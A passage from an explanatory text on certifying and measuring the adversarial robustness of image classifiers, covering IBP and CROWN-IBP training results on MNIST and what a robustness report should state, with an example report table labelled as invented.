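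The comparison between methods can't separate these properties completely, because the methods differ in several ways. An experiment with loosened IBP bounds offers better evidence. Jovanović and colleagues widened every range by a fixed amount, then made strictly tighter versions with discontinuities. At one level of widening on MNIST, the continuous version certified 73.4% of images. A tighter version with few discontinuities certified 78.3%, but one with many certified only 11.3%, about what a model would get by always predicting the same digit. Tighter bounds helped as long as the loss remained smooth enough to optimise.

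Attempts to repair the existing bounds often improved one property but damaged another, and none beat IBP. But the CROWN-IBP defence, which combines the CROWN-IBP (R) loss with the IBP loss during training, often outperforms IBP alone. Zhang and others used it to train the MNIST network whose limits are only 0.64 points apart.

### What a robustness report should state

For the 1,000 images at the start of this section, a usable report might contain the following, with invented details:

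| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat set | Each pixel value by at most 8/255, with full knowledge of the model and its defences |
| Images | 1,000, chosen at random from the test set |
| Losses | Cross-entropy, targeted DLR and margin loss |
| Search budget | 100 steps per gradient run, nine target classes, 5,000 gradient-free queries |
| Checks for failed attacks | No indicator triggered in the final attacks; gradient-free search added two errors |
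| Upper limit | 56% survived every attack |
| Lower limit | 40% certified by a named verifier, with a time limit per image |

Measuring robustness starts with defining the threat set, the changes an attacker may make to an input, because the results of an attack or certificate apply only to changes in that set. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type, the models did worse than random guessing.

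Reporting the search budget and the number of images lets readers judge how comparable two scores are. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack, tests a quarter of the images, and warns that its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. A half-point advantage over a leaderboard entry is therefore not evidence of progress. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error alone is 0.9 points.

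The report should also say which attacks the tester adapted to the defence and what each indicator showed before and after any repairs. "AutoAttack found no further errors" means much less for a randomised defence if the tester ran the version meant for ordinary models.

If no verifier can handle the model, the report should say that no lower limit above zero is known.
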